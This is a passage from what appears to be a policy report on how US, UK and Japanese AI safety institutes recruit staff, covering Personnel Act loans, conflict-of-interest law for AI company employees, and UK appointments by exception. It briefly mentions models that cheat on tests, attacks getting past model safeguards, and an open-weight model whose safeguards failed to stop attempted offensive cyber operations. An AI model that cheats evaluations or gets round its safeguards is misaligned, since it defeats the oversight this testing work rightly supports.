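The foundation normally has to pay the university because most federal agencies have no legal power to accept gifts. It often pays through another nonprofit, which charges a fee for managing the placement, so the foundation's real cost would be somewhat higher than in the table. The Partnership warns agencies not to use a university to hide a payment that would look improper if the foundation made it directly, for example because the foundation has business before the agency. Critics have raised wider concerns about foundations paying for government staff, mainly over fellowships.

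The Partnership says it is exceptionally rare for an agency to borrow a researcher without paying any reimbursement, although the Office of Evaluation Sciences has arranged some of these loans for academics who were on sabbatical or had a fellowship from their own university.

Cost sharing lets a professor keep a university salary, but that salary is far below what a company would pay. If the Federation of American Scientists is right that senior industry researchers earn about $1 million or more, the professor in the example has already given up most of that by staying at a university. The act therefore works best for people who have chosen academic or nonprofit work and would take a pay cut only if they moved to a federal salary. It doesn't help the government recruit a researcher who has just left a PhD for a company.

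### Other ways to bring researchers in

The US government has several other routes, and LawAI has compared the main ones. An agency can appoint someone as an expert or consultant, or use Schedule A, a set of exceptions to ordinary competitive hiring. NIST also has direct-hire authority and takes guest researchers.

| Route | Who is eligible | Who pays | How fast | What work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
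| Personnel Act assignment | Career staff of universities, eligible nonprofits, federally funded research centres and other governments | The agency, the home employer or both; a foundation can reimburse the home employer | Usually three to six months, sometimes a year | Most work, including leading projects, but no formal supervision of federal staff |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff and independent researchers | The agency, up to $164,301 a year in 2026, unless the person waives pay | Can be quick, but internal reviews may slow it down | Specialist advice and projects, but not the work of regular staff |
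| Schedule A appointment | Depends on the exception; most are open to people from any employer | The agency, on the federal pay scale | Typically weeks or months | Depends on the exception; some limit the days worked each year |
| Direct hire at the US centre | US citizens with the required experience | The agency | No rating or ranking of applicants; no average published | Ordinary staff work, including leading teams |
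| NIST guest researcher | Terms not given in the centre's call for interest | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Expert appointments are open to anyone, but experts can't do work that the agency's regular employees already do or fill in when it is short of staff. The US centre's regular employees test models, so its lawyers might object to hiring an outside expert to do the same. They would be less likely to object if the expert did something the centre's staff can't do, such as checking whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work in a real laboratory.

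Experts who work only as needed can serve indefinitely. Those who work more than half-time can normally serve for one year, which can be extended once for another year. They can also waive their government pay and keep their salary from an outside employer, which the law would otherwise forbid.

An exception in Schedule A lets agencies hire university faculty for up to 130 working days a year. That is about half a working year, enough for a summer and a day or two a week in term. The agency doesn't need an agreement with the university, so hiring this way may be faster than a loan. But it has to pay the professor itself, on the federal scale.

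Another Schedule A exception lets agencies hire for critical needs, but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. A third covers fellowships and exchange programmes for up to four years. OPM can create further exceptions without Congress, so it could write one for AI researchers if the existing ones proved too narrow.

A professor who wants to spend two years at the US centre on a university salary would do best with a Personnel Act loan. The faculty exception looks simpler for a few months of work. Direct hire suits someone willing to become an ordinary federal employee, with federal pay and no guaranteed job to return to unless their university grants them leave.

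### What the US centre has used

At least two of the US centre's early leaders were on loan from universities when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. One was Adam Russell of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). He served under the Personnel Act as chief vision officer, responsible for the centre's strategy, according to ISI's *Adam Russell*.

The other was Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford. He joined as a senior adviser in April 2024 and thinks he was about the fifth person there. The Department of Commerce said he was on "public service leave" and assigned him to work with civil society groups. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, said that Stanford had loaned him to the government during his sabbatical. He described a law that allows outside organisations to pay for people to work in government, but didn't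 name it. The Personnel Act is the most likely candidate.

Congress had not given the institute its own funding, so the Department of Commerce paid for it with leftover money from its budget. Rob Reich, who took leave from Stanford to serve as a senior advisor, joked that this made one of his main qualifications "I didn't cost the government anything". A university programme that helps faculty spend time in public service supported his leave, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024).

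Reich left on January 17, 2025, shortly before the new administration took office. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* had announced a nine-month placement, so he left roughly when Stanford had expected. He had seriously considered staying longer but decided against it, partly because the institute's future was uncertain and partly because he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on his own projects.

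A professor who joins an agency on sabbatical costs it nothing but gives up research time that doesn't come often. If the government had reimbursed Stanford for an ordinary leave of absence, Reich would not have had to choose between the institute and his sabbatical projects, though he might still have left because of the change of administration.

Russell has used the act repeatedly. The University of Maryland had earlier lent him to the government to help set up a federal health research agency, and he is now on loan to the National Science Foundation, which calls its borrowed scientists rotators. He had also spent about a decade managing research programmes in government. That experience made him useful to a new institute, but it also means he is not an example of the act drawing a newcomer into public service.

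Russell and Reich worked on strategy and relations with outside groups rather than testing models, and Reich also helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Russell trained as an anthropologist, and Reich says he is not a deeply technical AI safety researcher. Their work was useful to a new institute, but it doesn't show that the act can bring in the machine learning researchers who are hardest to hire. NIST doesn't appear to have named any such researcher on loan under the act.

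On December 19, 2025, NIST invited AI specialists to express interest in working with the centre through federal jobs, guest research or collaborations with nonprofits. It was looking for software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and experts in cyber security and measurement. Suggested projects included testing whether attackers can take control of AI agents and measuring how much AI raises people's productivity. NIST didn't mention the Personnel Act, although a collaboration with a nonprofit could include a loan of staff.

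The centre has also advertised technical posts under direct-hire authority. NIST sought someone to assess American and foreign models for the Frontier Assessment team and, in a separate notice, engineers and scientists to study the security of AI agents. Applicants sent a résumé of no more than two pages and could choose to answer four unscored questions, but not with a chatbot's help.

The two notices addressed one of LawAI's complaints about government hiring, that it favours people with advanced degrees. Applicants could qualify only through experience; degrees didn't count. The lower grade required a year of specialised experience at a set level, which could include unpaid work.

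These jobs are less secure than a loan. Appointments can run for up to four years without another competition, but new staff may have to serve a year of probation, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest. A professor on loan might also have to leave early, but would have a university job to go back to. In early 2025, Reich worried that the government's cuts to employees on probation might accidentally damage the institute. Someone on a university's payroll doesn't face the same risk from such cuts.

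NIST hasn't published how many researchers have come to the centre on loan, how it shared the costs or what they achieved. It also hasn't published these details for its guest researchers, or described the response to the December call. Russell and Reich are known because they held senior posts and their universities wrote about them, so there may have been others in more junior roles.

The gap extends well beyond NIST. In 2022, GAO found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on these loans and didn't know how often agencies used them, and recommended that it collect more data. GAO also concluded that agencies were making little use of the act, but it had looked only at selected agencies, and how much the others used it was unknown.

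The centre could still be borrowing people, although all six of its teams had stopped hiring by September 30, 2026. An agency doesn't need a vacant post to take someone on loan, and a university or foundation can cover the cost. But OPM warns agencies not to use loans to get around limits on staff numbers, so the centre would have to show that it was borrowing a researcher for the work itself.

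## Can an AI company's employee work for the institute that tests its models?

An AI company's employee can work for a government institute in the US or the UK, but in the US they can almost never work on their employer's own models. Companies can't lend staff to the US centre under the Personnel Act. This includes public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose), such as Anthropic. LawAI thinks OpenAI might qualify to lend staff, depending on whether its nonprofit or its for-profit part employs the person.

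US agencies can still bring in company staff through an expert appointment or the Schedule A exception for exchange programmes. They can also contract with the company to have its staff do the work. Deciding what these people may work on is harder.

### One engineer, two models

Suppose an engineer, Ellen, has spent four years building safeguards at an AI company, Northgate. The US centre asks her to test Northgate's next model, and then the next model from its main rival, Calder. What she may do depends on whether she is on loan from Northgate, has resigned but kept her Northgate shares, or has resigned and sold them.

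The most important rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars federal employees from playing a significant personal part in a specific government matter if the outcome would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also covers the financial interests of an employee's spouse, an outside employer and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if it is wilful.

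If Ellen is on loan from Northgate, she can't test its model. A bad result could delay the launch or lose Northgate a government contract, and Northgate's interests count as hers even if she owns no shares. She probably can't test Calder's model either. The two companies sell similar products to the same customers, so a bad result for Calder could be worth a lot to Northgate. In a similar example in federal ethics regulations, an adviser who owns shares in the maker of the only comparable drug on the market can't review a rival's new drug without a waiver.

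If Ellen has resigned from Northgate but kept her shares, she has a personal conflict of interest. Suppose the shares are worth $2 million and a damaging report would cut Northgate's value by 5%. She would lose $100,000, about half the top salary that the US centre advertised for a research scientist in December 2025. A damaging report on Calder could make her richer. An agency can waive the rule if it decides that an interest is too small to affect someone's work, but it would struggle to justify that decision for a $2 million holding.

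If she has sold her shares, section 208 no longer applies to her old job. For a year after she leaves Northgate, a separate ethics regulation still discourages her from working on matters that involve the company if a reasonable person would question her impartiality, though the agency can authorise her to do so sooner. She can test Calder's model immediately.

| Ellen's position | Can she test Northgate's model in the US? | Can she test Calder's? |
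|---|---|---|
| On loan from Northgate | No, without a waiver | Probably not, without a waiver |
| Resigned, kept her shares | No, unless she sells them or gets a waiver | Probably not while she holds them |
| Resigned, sold her shares | Normally after a year, or sooner if the agency authorises it | Yes |

The answers about Calder are less certain because they depend on how closely it competes with Northgate. If Calder made only medical imaging software, its test results would hardly affect Northgate, and Ellen could work on them in any of the three positions. But companies that build frontier models mostly compete directly.

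### Shares that are hard to give up

AI companies usually pay part of a researcher's salary in shares that vest, which means the researcher comes to own them in stages over several years. The US Office of Government Ethics, which advises agencies on conflict-of-interest rules, treats unvested shares as a potential conflict, even though their holder might never own them. LawAI reports that under the office's guidance, the potential conflict begins when the employee receives the award. The same goes for options that the employee hasn't used.

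A researcher who resigns normally loses any unvested shares, which removes that part of the conflict of interest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit over his fears about AI, left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Coxon wasn't joining a government, but a researcher who left for one at the same point would also lose all their equity.

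Vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell because there may be no ready buyer, and holders often have to wait until the company arranges a sale. The ethics rules include a small exemption for publicly traded shares, but it doesn't cover private ones.

Northgate could help by letting Ellen's shares vest early so that she could sell them. But a federal employee generally can't accept outside pay for government work, and LawAI warns that early vesting could break this rule if it happens after the person has joined. If the shares vest before she joins, the ethics regulations can keep her away from Northgate matters for two years if the vesting counts as an unusual payment of more than $10,000 made because she is leaving for government.

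### Lighter rules for short-term staff

An agency can designate someone a "special government employee" if it expects them to work no more than 130 days, about half a working year, in any 365-day period. The agency must make this estimate in good faith before the person starts. Someone who unexpectedly works longer keeps the status for the rest of the period. Agencies use the designation fairly often. LawAI cites a federal count of about 2,000 such employees a year between 2005 and 2014, excluding members of federal boards.

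The main advantage of being a special government employee is exemption from the ban on outside pay for government work. Northgate could keep paying Ellen's full salary for the days she spent at the US centre, even if the centre paid her too. The exemption also removes the problem with early vesting after she joins. Special government employees can also accept payment for outside teaching, speaking and writing more freely than other staff, though this matters more to academics.

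None of this exempts Ellen from section 208, so she still could not test Northgate's model. The designation makes the loan of a company employee affordable, but not much more useful to a testing institute.

The personal conflict laws generally don't apply to contractors, and LawAI says that a contractor's shares in the contracting company don't raise the same concern. Agencies still have to guard against conflicts that affect the whole company, such as Northgate using what it learned on one contract to win the next. Northgate would have an obvious conflict if it were hired to test its own model or Calder's. A contract would make more sense for work such as building a simulated computer network on which the centre's own staff could test any model.

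### How the UK rules differ

The UK leaves much more to the department's judgement. Under the Civil Service Management Code, civil servants must declare any business interests or shareholdings, including those of close family, that they could further through their official position. They must then follow the department's instructions on whether to keep, sell or otherwise manage them. The UK has no close equivalent of section 208, which makes it a crime to work on a matter while holding shares that create a conflict of interest.

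UK government departments can take secondees without open competition, normally for up to two years, under the Civil Service Commission's recruitment principles. The department, the company and the secondee would usually sign an agreement covering cost, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An AI company employee on loan to the UK institute would have to declare their job and any shares, and their managers would decide which tests they could join.

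The institute's managers could, in principle, let her test Northgate's model. That would be a strange decision, since anyone who knew where she worked would see a favourable result as worthless. But they might reasonably let her explain Northgate's safeguards to the people running the test. They have more freedom than American managers to choose such a compromise, and outsiders are less likely to find out what they chose. The institute doesn't appear to have published rules on which tests people with company ties may join.

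The AI Security Institute has been willing to consider secondees for senior jobs. In August 2025 it advertised for someone to direct its safeguards team, its cyber and autonomous systems team or its control team, or to propose a new one. In the notice, *Research Director* (2025), the institute invited senior people in industry to apply, asked for at least 12 months and wrote, "We may be able to support secondments." A company employee on secondment could therefore have ended up directing the team that tests the company's safeguards, unless the institute had arranged for someone else to handle those tests.

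### What happens when they go back

The permanent US ban on representing others also applies to people on Personnel Act loans. It would stop Ellen from arguing Calder's case to the government over a test she had run, but not from returning to Northgate the next day and working on its next model.

Ellen would return to Northgate knowing things about Calder's model, perhaps which attacks got past its safeguards or how well it wrote code months before its release. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learned at work, but nobody can check whether her new ideas at Northgate came from Calder, and she might not know herself.

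Some home employers are more cautious than the law requires. LawAI describes guidance from MIT's lawyers that bars staff who work on a matter as special government employees from working on it after they return. A company that applied the same rule would lose some of what it hoped to gain from the loan, and an engineer might be kept off a promising project because of a few months in government.

The UK's Business Appointment Rules cover jobs that civil servants take within two years of leaving. For most staff, the department decides whether to approve a job, delay it or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying the government. Staff need approval if, for example, they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, as nearly anyone who has tested several companies' unreleased models will have.

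The rules normally don't apply to secondees who return to the employer that lent them and stay there for two years. This exemption makes sense for university staff, but for AI company staff it covers the riskiest case, in which an engineer sees a rival's model and then goes straight back to work. The UK institute would have to address this risk in the secondment agreement, most simply by keeping Ellen away from Calder's model.

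Both countries also have to watch for people who plan their next job while still in their current one. If Ellen has left Northgate for good and starts discussing a job with Calder, section 208 treats Calder's interests as hers once negotiations begin. She then has to stop testing Calder's model, and her colleagues will be able to guess that she is negotiating with the company.

### Have companies lent anyone?

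It isn't clear whether an AI company has ever lent a researcher to the UK institute. Some companies expressed interest in doing so in 2023, but the institute has named no one on loan from a frontier developer. Its best-known recruits from such companies, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, took jobs at the institute and are now its chief scientist and chief technology officer. The best-documented secondment is Shahar Avin's, from Cambridge.

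Companies may have lent employees to institutes without either side announcing it. A company has little reason to publicise such a loan, since people would ask whether the employee had tested the company's own models.

Japan's institute works more closely with companies, though it does a different job. A government information technology agency hosts it, and public research bodies such as RIKEN support it. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes a working group on business demonstrations whose members come mainly from the private sector. The members identify uses of AI that need safety evaluation, share their business experience and discuss common problems. The institute's Japanese-language recruitment pamphlet lists joint work by industry, government and academia as one of its distinguishing features.

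Companies can contribute to such a group without lending anyone. An engineer from a bank or a carmaker can attend meetings, explain how the company uses AI, and return to their usual job. The institute hasn't made clear how many of its own staff are on loan from companies or what they may work on, so we can learn little from its experience about how well full secondments work.

The conflict is also milder in Japan. In slides about its role, the Japan AI Safety Institute says that it "is not an R&D organization". It surveys AI safety, studies evaluation methods and helps write standards. A company representative who helps write a guide to testing may push for one that suits the company, but other members can read the draft and object. A biased test of an unreleased model would be much harder to notice, because few people see the model or the raw results.

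That difference may shrink. In a 2025 report, the Japan AI Safety Institute names developing its own capacity to evaluate AI as a future direction. *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (Asia News Network, 2025) reports that the government planned that December to double the institute's staff. If Japan fills some of those posts with people from companies that build models, it will need rules on which staff can test which models.

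### Paul Christiano

Two disputes over hiring at the US centre involved former employees of AI companies. Selling shares could not have resolved the objections in either case.

Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he did early work on training models with people's ratings of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded a nonprofit research group. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported in March 2024 that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his potential appointment to what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The government had not yet announced the appointment.

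According to the report, staff feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. Critics of effective altruism think it concentrates on future catastrophes and neglects problems that people can measure now, such as bias and misinformation. One source also alleged that the agency had rushed Christiano through hiring without telling anyone. The appointment reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

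VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not responded when the article appeared. Slashdot's later *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the report "controversial" and the staff opposition a rumour. Some unhappiness at NIST seems likely, but two anonymous sources are not enough evidence of a staff revolt.

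Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks under President Biden's executive order. He also sympathised with the staff, because NIST was used to careful measurement and the government now wanted it to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists. He didn't accept the complaint about speed, because the executive order's deadlines required quick hiring.

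Raimondo still appointed Christiano head of AI safety, announcing him alongside Adam Russell and Rob Reich in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No resignations over the appointment seem to have become public.

Christiano did have a tie to a company that the institute would test, though VentureBeat didn't mention it. He had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and he stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job. Anthropic says that its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Critics could still reasonably have asked whether he should assess Anthropic's models so soon after leaving the trust. That objection would have been narrower than the one they made, and he could have met it by recusing himself from those assessments. Recusal can't remove the influence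 of someone's general view of which AI risks matter most, particularly if their job is to decide which risks to test for.

### Collin Burns

Collin Burns worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in December 2024. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose him to direct the US centre. He was out within a week, and there are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post reported that Burns started on Monday, April 20, and that the White House pushed him out on Thursday. He was asked to resign that afternoon. The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his work at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reproduces parts of the Post's story.

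*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that the department had picked Burns but chose Chris Fall while Burns was still in the "onboarding process". A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but gave no reason.

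The two accounts may describe the same four days. New employees often spend their first week on paperwork and briefings, so Burns could have started work on Monday and still have been in onboarding on Thursday. According to a note at the end of the Daily Signal story, an earlier version reported that Burns "would leave" the centre, which fits the Post's account that he was already there. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary in August that Burns "was ousted just four days into his tenure", but Khanna (2026) cited the Post, so his letter isn't independent evidence. He asked the department to give its specific reasons by September 1.

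Accounts differ mainly on why Burns lost the job. The Post's explanation is more specific, and the timing supports it. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reports that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the two sides were fighting in court. The defence secretary had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Burns's last employer was therefore in open conflict with the administration that had just hired him. But the Post's explanation comes from anonymous sources, and the department has neither confirmed nor explained it.

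A financial conflict is a poor explanation for Burns's removal. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. If Ball was right, Burns had already done what section 208 would have required. He might still have needed to recuse himself from work on Anthropic's models for a year, which would have been awkward for the director of a small testing centre. But a deputy could have handled those tests, and nobody quoted in the reports gave this as the reason.

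The order of events was particularly hard on Burns. He gave up the stock before he knew that the White House would accept him, and he couldn't expect to get it back. An agency can reduce this risk by getting every necessary political approval before it asks a candidate to sell anything. Future candidates from AI companies will probably want that assurance in writing, and even then a new dispute between their old employer and the government could end the job. (Fall had no such history with an AI company, and he resigned after three months.)

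### The argument for borrowing from companies

The best reason to borrow staff from companies is still their up-to-date knowledge. LawAI's survey of the skills government would need in an AI crisis found that some are concentrated in companies, including large-scale engineering and the prevention of abuse in AI products. Preventing abuse includes detecting users who try to trick a model into helping with an attack, and only a company with millions of users sees many real attempts.

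LawAI names METR, a nonprofit, as a source of people who can evaluate models, and university laboratories as a source of people who study attacks on models. Both can already lend staff under the Personnel Act. The US centre mostly evaluates models, so it needs staff on loan from companies less than a government trying to contain a runaway system would.

Lending Ellen to the institute also avoids the pay gap between the two employers, and her Northgate shares can keep vesting. Northgate does without a good engineer for a while, but she comes back understanding how government tests work. The company would also expect better relations with the government, and critics see those better relations as one of the main dangers.

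### The argument against

An engineer seconded from an AI company has divided loyalties. Ellen's promotion, pay and next project depend on managers at Northgate, where she will return within a year or two. This can affect her work even if she is honest. When a test gives an ambiguous result, she may find the innocent explanation more convincing because she knows and likes the people who built the model.

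The company may also benefit in ways that test results don't show. Ellen will learn what the institute looks for, so Northgate can prepare its next model to do well. She may persuade her colleagues at the institute to adopt tests that Northgate already uses. LawAI points out that a company whose model had caused a crisis could limit the damage to its reputation by taking part in the government's response.

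The third concern is leaks, which may worry rival companies more than the government. Testing is voluntary, so if Calder learns that a Northgate employee works at the US centre, it can withhold its model or share less about it. Losing access to a frontier model would hurt the centre far more than gaining one engineer would help it.

Supporters reply that institutes can control what borrowed staff see. LawAI suggests "ethical walls", rules and technical barriers that keep people away from certain files and decisions. Large law firms use these walls when they act for competing clients. They are harder to maintain in a centre of about 20 people, who may all share the same tools and discuss the same results.

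Leaks are less of a concern when a model's weights are public. Anyone can download such a model, so an engineer on loan from an AI company learns few secrets by testing it. In July 2026 the UK institute and the US centre jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Khanna's letter, they found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Bias would still be a worry in tests like this, because an American company benefits if its government declares a Chinese competitor dangerous.

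Excluding companies from the Personnel Act doesn't prevent their influence either. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to hire staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor, which some people called a conflict of interest. Their support for the same policies doesn't prove that the funding influenced them. But if there was a conflict, it came from ties to a donor, and banning companies from lending staff to the government would not have prevented it.

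### Proposals to let companies lend staff

LawAI's first choice is a new hiring power for AI specialists in a crisis, open to people from any employer. As an alternative, it suggests that Congress let companies lend staff under the Personnel Act or create a separate exchange programme for AI security. It accepts that people have good reason to worry about corporate influence, and proposes several safeguards:

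- shorter time limits than ordinary Personnel Act loans have
- a duty on agencies to tell Congress when they use the power
- a ban on borrowed staff making policy decisions or writing rules
- a requirement that the agency can't find the skills, or enough people with them, by other means

Congress could also limit the loans to emergencies. LawAI is wary of this because agencies tend to stretch the meaning of "emergency" over time, and because the government needs to recruit and vet people before a crisis starts. LawAI would rather limit the length of the loans and the tasks loaned employees do.

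The Pentagon already runs a programme of this kind, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which lets company employees work there for a limited time. Congress created it in a defence law for the 2017 fiscal year. It is still operating, so borrowing employees from companies is at least workable in a large department. LawAI says someone still needs to examine how the Pentagon handles the ethical problems.

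One of the Pentagon's rules would be a problem for a testing institute. Under section 1599g of title 10 of the U.S. Code, a borrowed employee may not have access to trade secrets or other private information commercially valuable to the company that lent them. A logistics expert can do plenty of useful work under that restriction, but Ellen couldn't see Calder's unreleased model, and section 208 would keep her from working on Northgate's.

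LawAI's main argument for accepting the risk also applies less well to a testing institute. The argument is about a short emergency in which borrowed engineers solve technical problems for days or weeks, with little opportunity to shape policy. But the UK institute asks senior staff to stay for at least a year, and the US centre tests models from one company after another. A judgement about whether a model is dangerous can also matter as much as a policy decision.

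While Ellen is on loan to an institute, she could still build simulated networks for hacking tests, train permanent staff to recognise a model that is cheating, or explain how companies usually detect abuse. Most of this work would not require access to a competitor's model, and other people could check what she had built before using it. Her work could still favour Northgate, for instance if her simulated network suited the way its models operate, so the institute would want someone with no ties to the company to review the design. If the institute needs her to run the tests, it should hire her outright and have her sell her shares first.

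## What do fixed-term posts and fellowships add?

Secondments and joint appointments suit people whose employer will share them or keep a job open for them. Fixed-term posts are also open to people who have just finished a PhD or resigned from an AI company, and the UK institute has hired technical staff this way since at least 2024. Fellowships recruit people in groups, and another organisation often selects or pays them. The largest fellowships mostly send people to other parts of government, so they help AI safety institutes less than one might expect from their size.

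### Hiring without open competition in the UK

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The department advertises the post publicly and has to offer it to the best candidate. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

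The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) lists ten exceptions, of which three could cover researchers. A department can make a temporary appointment if the job is too urgent or too brief for a full competition. It can also take someone on secondment, or appoint a person with highly specialist skills if a competition probably wouldn't find anyone suitable in time. Each of these exceptions allows appointments of up to two years, and anything longer needs the Commission's approval.

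Departments make most of these appointments on their own authority. They need the Commission's permission if the job is at director level (pay band 2 of the senior civil service) or pays as much as a director's job. The pay threshold was £88,000 in 2018 and has probably risen since. With the technical allowance, an ordinary research engineer at the institute can earn more than that, so the institute has needed the Commission's permission to hire engineers at that pay.

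In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help. AI specialists expected to start work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The two bodies then set up a pilot of "class approvals", in which the Commission approves a set number of appointments to specified kinds of role before the institute knows whom it will hire. The institute puts candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and reports its appointments to the Commission, which checks that it has kept to the conditions.

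The pilot began with a small number of posts. The Commission later raised the allowance because it was satisfied with the institute's reporting, and it has since extended the method to other public bodies. It issued 10 class approvals across government in the year to March 2025, according to its annual report (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One let the Ministry of Defence bring Australians into the UK's nuclear submarine programme for up to five years.

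An appointment by exception can still involve a public advert and a demanding selection process. In August 2024 the institute advertised for a research scientist, and the contract type in the notice reposted by Jobijoba was "Temporary (not fair and open)". Candidates could face a coding test, a take-home technical test and four interviews. The institute asked for at least 12 months and four days a week. It assessed applications as they came in.

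The main gain is probably that the institute can make offers sooner. In an open competition, a department cannot appoint anyone who did less well than a candidate it turned down. With an exception to open competition, the institute can make a strong candidate an offer without waiting to see who else applies, which matters when the candidate also has an offer from a company.

### Who the institute hired this way

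The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the people whom departments appointed under class approvals at director-level pay. It includes 15 appointments to the institute between April and October 2025, all temporary and for 24 months. The appointees included the heads of testing and alignment, several research and software engineers, and a chief information security officer.

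The other 18 of the 33 people on the list were all secondees. Twelve of those were lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months. The institute was the only body on the list to use its class approval to hire people outright. That fits its need for people from AI companies, who may not have an employer willing to lend them.

Shahar Avin, who is on the list, first came to the institute on secondment from Cambridge to run its grant programme. In July 2025 the Commission recorded him as a data scientist on a two-year temporary appointment. A secondment can therefore lead to a longer stay, although this is only one case.

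Fifteen is a minimum, because the list leaves out people who earn less than a director, people whose names the department withheld for confidentiality and people who accepted a post but never started. DSIT, the institute's parent department, made 13 appointments by exception in July 2024 and 3 in August, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for the institute, but did not give a number.

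All 15 people were hired under the exception for temporary appointments, which is a slightly odd choice. That exception is meant for urgent or short-lived jobs and doesn't require unusual skills. The exception for highly specialist skills seems to fit AI researchers better. Nobody expects the job of leading alignment research to disappear after two years, so the institute presumably argued that the hiring was urgent. That was easy to argue in 2024, but it gets harder as the institute gets older and has had time to plan an open competition.

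### How closely the regulator checks

Appointments by exception became politically sensitive soon after the pilot's first year began. After the July 2024 general election, critics accused the new government of "cronyism" for appointing a handful of people with Labour Party links to senior posts (Brecknell, 2024, *Appointments row*). The Commission responded by reviewing 550 appointments by exception that departments had made on their own authority in July and August.

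The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) was largely reassuring, but it relied on what departments reported about themselves. In some cases departments had given little reason for not holding a competition, and some had asked for the full two years without explaining why they couldn't hold one sooner. The Commission wants temporary appointments to be short and a full competition to follow as soon as possible. Its *Appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 52% of the 70 organisations the Commission regulates had fully carried out its recommendations and the rest had done so partly.

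All 15 of the institute's listed appointments were for the full two years. A sensible reason is that few people would leave an AI company or move to London for a six-month job. But the review didn't test that reason, because it covered only appointments that departments could make without the Commission's approval, which excluded the institute's best-paid staff.

The Commission rarely refuses a request. In the year to March 2025 it considered 461 requests about exceptions, approved 421 as submitted, approved 32 in part and turned down 8. It might be too lenient, or departments might equally be talking to it first and dropping the weak cases, as it encourages them to do. The Commission also audited DSIT's recruitment as a whole and rated the department "fair". It gave 19 other organisations the same rating, 13 a higher one and six a lower one.

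Only the regulator and the institute have described how well class approvals work, and they designed the scheme together. Jade Leung of the institute said the process let it "compete successfully" for sought-after people. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had helped without lowering standards. Both statements may be true, but checking them would take figures that neither body has published:

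- how many appointments the Commission allowed and how many the institute made
- how long hiring took before the pilot and during it
- how many candidates turned down an offer, and where they went instead
- how people hired this way performed compared with colleagues who won an open competition

The first two would be easy to release. The last would be hard to measure in any organisation, but outsiders could learn something even from the share of appointees who finished their two years. Unsuccessful candidates can't help much either, because the Commission accepts complaints about competitions, and these posts are filled without one.

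The main ways for a researcher to stay beyond two years are to win an open competition or get an extension, because the department can make a temporary appointee permanent without a competition only in the most junior administrative grades. Extensions are common. In 2024–25, the Commission received 49 requests to extend appointments at director-level pay, and it approved 41 as submitted and 6 in part. But researchers still have to plan around the two-year limit, and they may start looking for another job well before their contract ends.

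### Who selects fellows and who pays them

The fellowship schemes below are the ones most relevant to government work on AI.

| Scheme | Who selects | Who pays | Usual length | Where fellows work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | The federal personnel office (OPM) screens applicants and agencies choose | The agency | Two years | Across the federal government |
| US Digital Corps | The federal government | The agency | Two years | Across the federal government |
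| Presidential Innovation Fellows | The General Services Administration | The federal government | About a year at first | Across the federal government |
| NRC Research Associateship | The National Academies | The federal government | About two years | Federal laboratories, and one team at the US centre |
| Horizon fellowship | The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit | Horizon, with money from foundations | One or two years | Federal agencies, Congress and think tanks |
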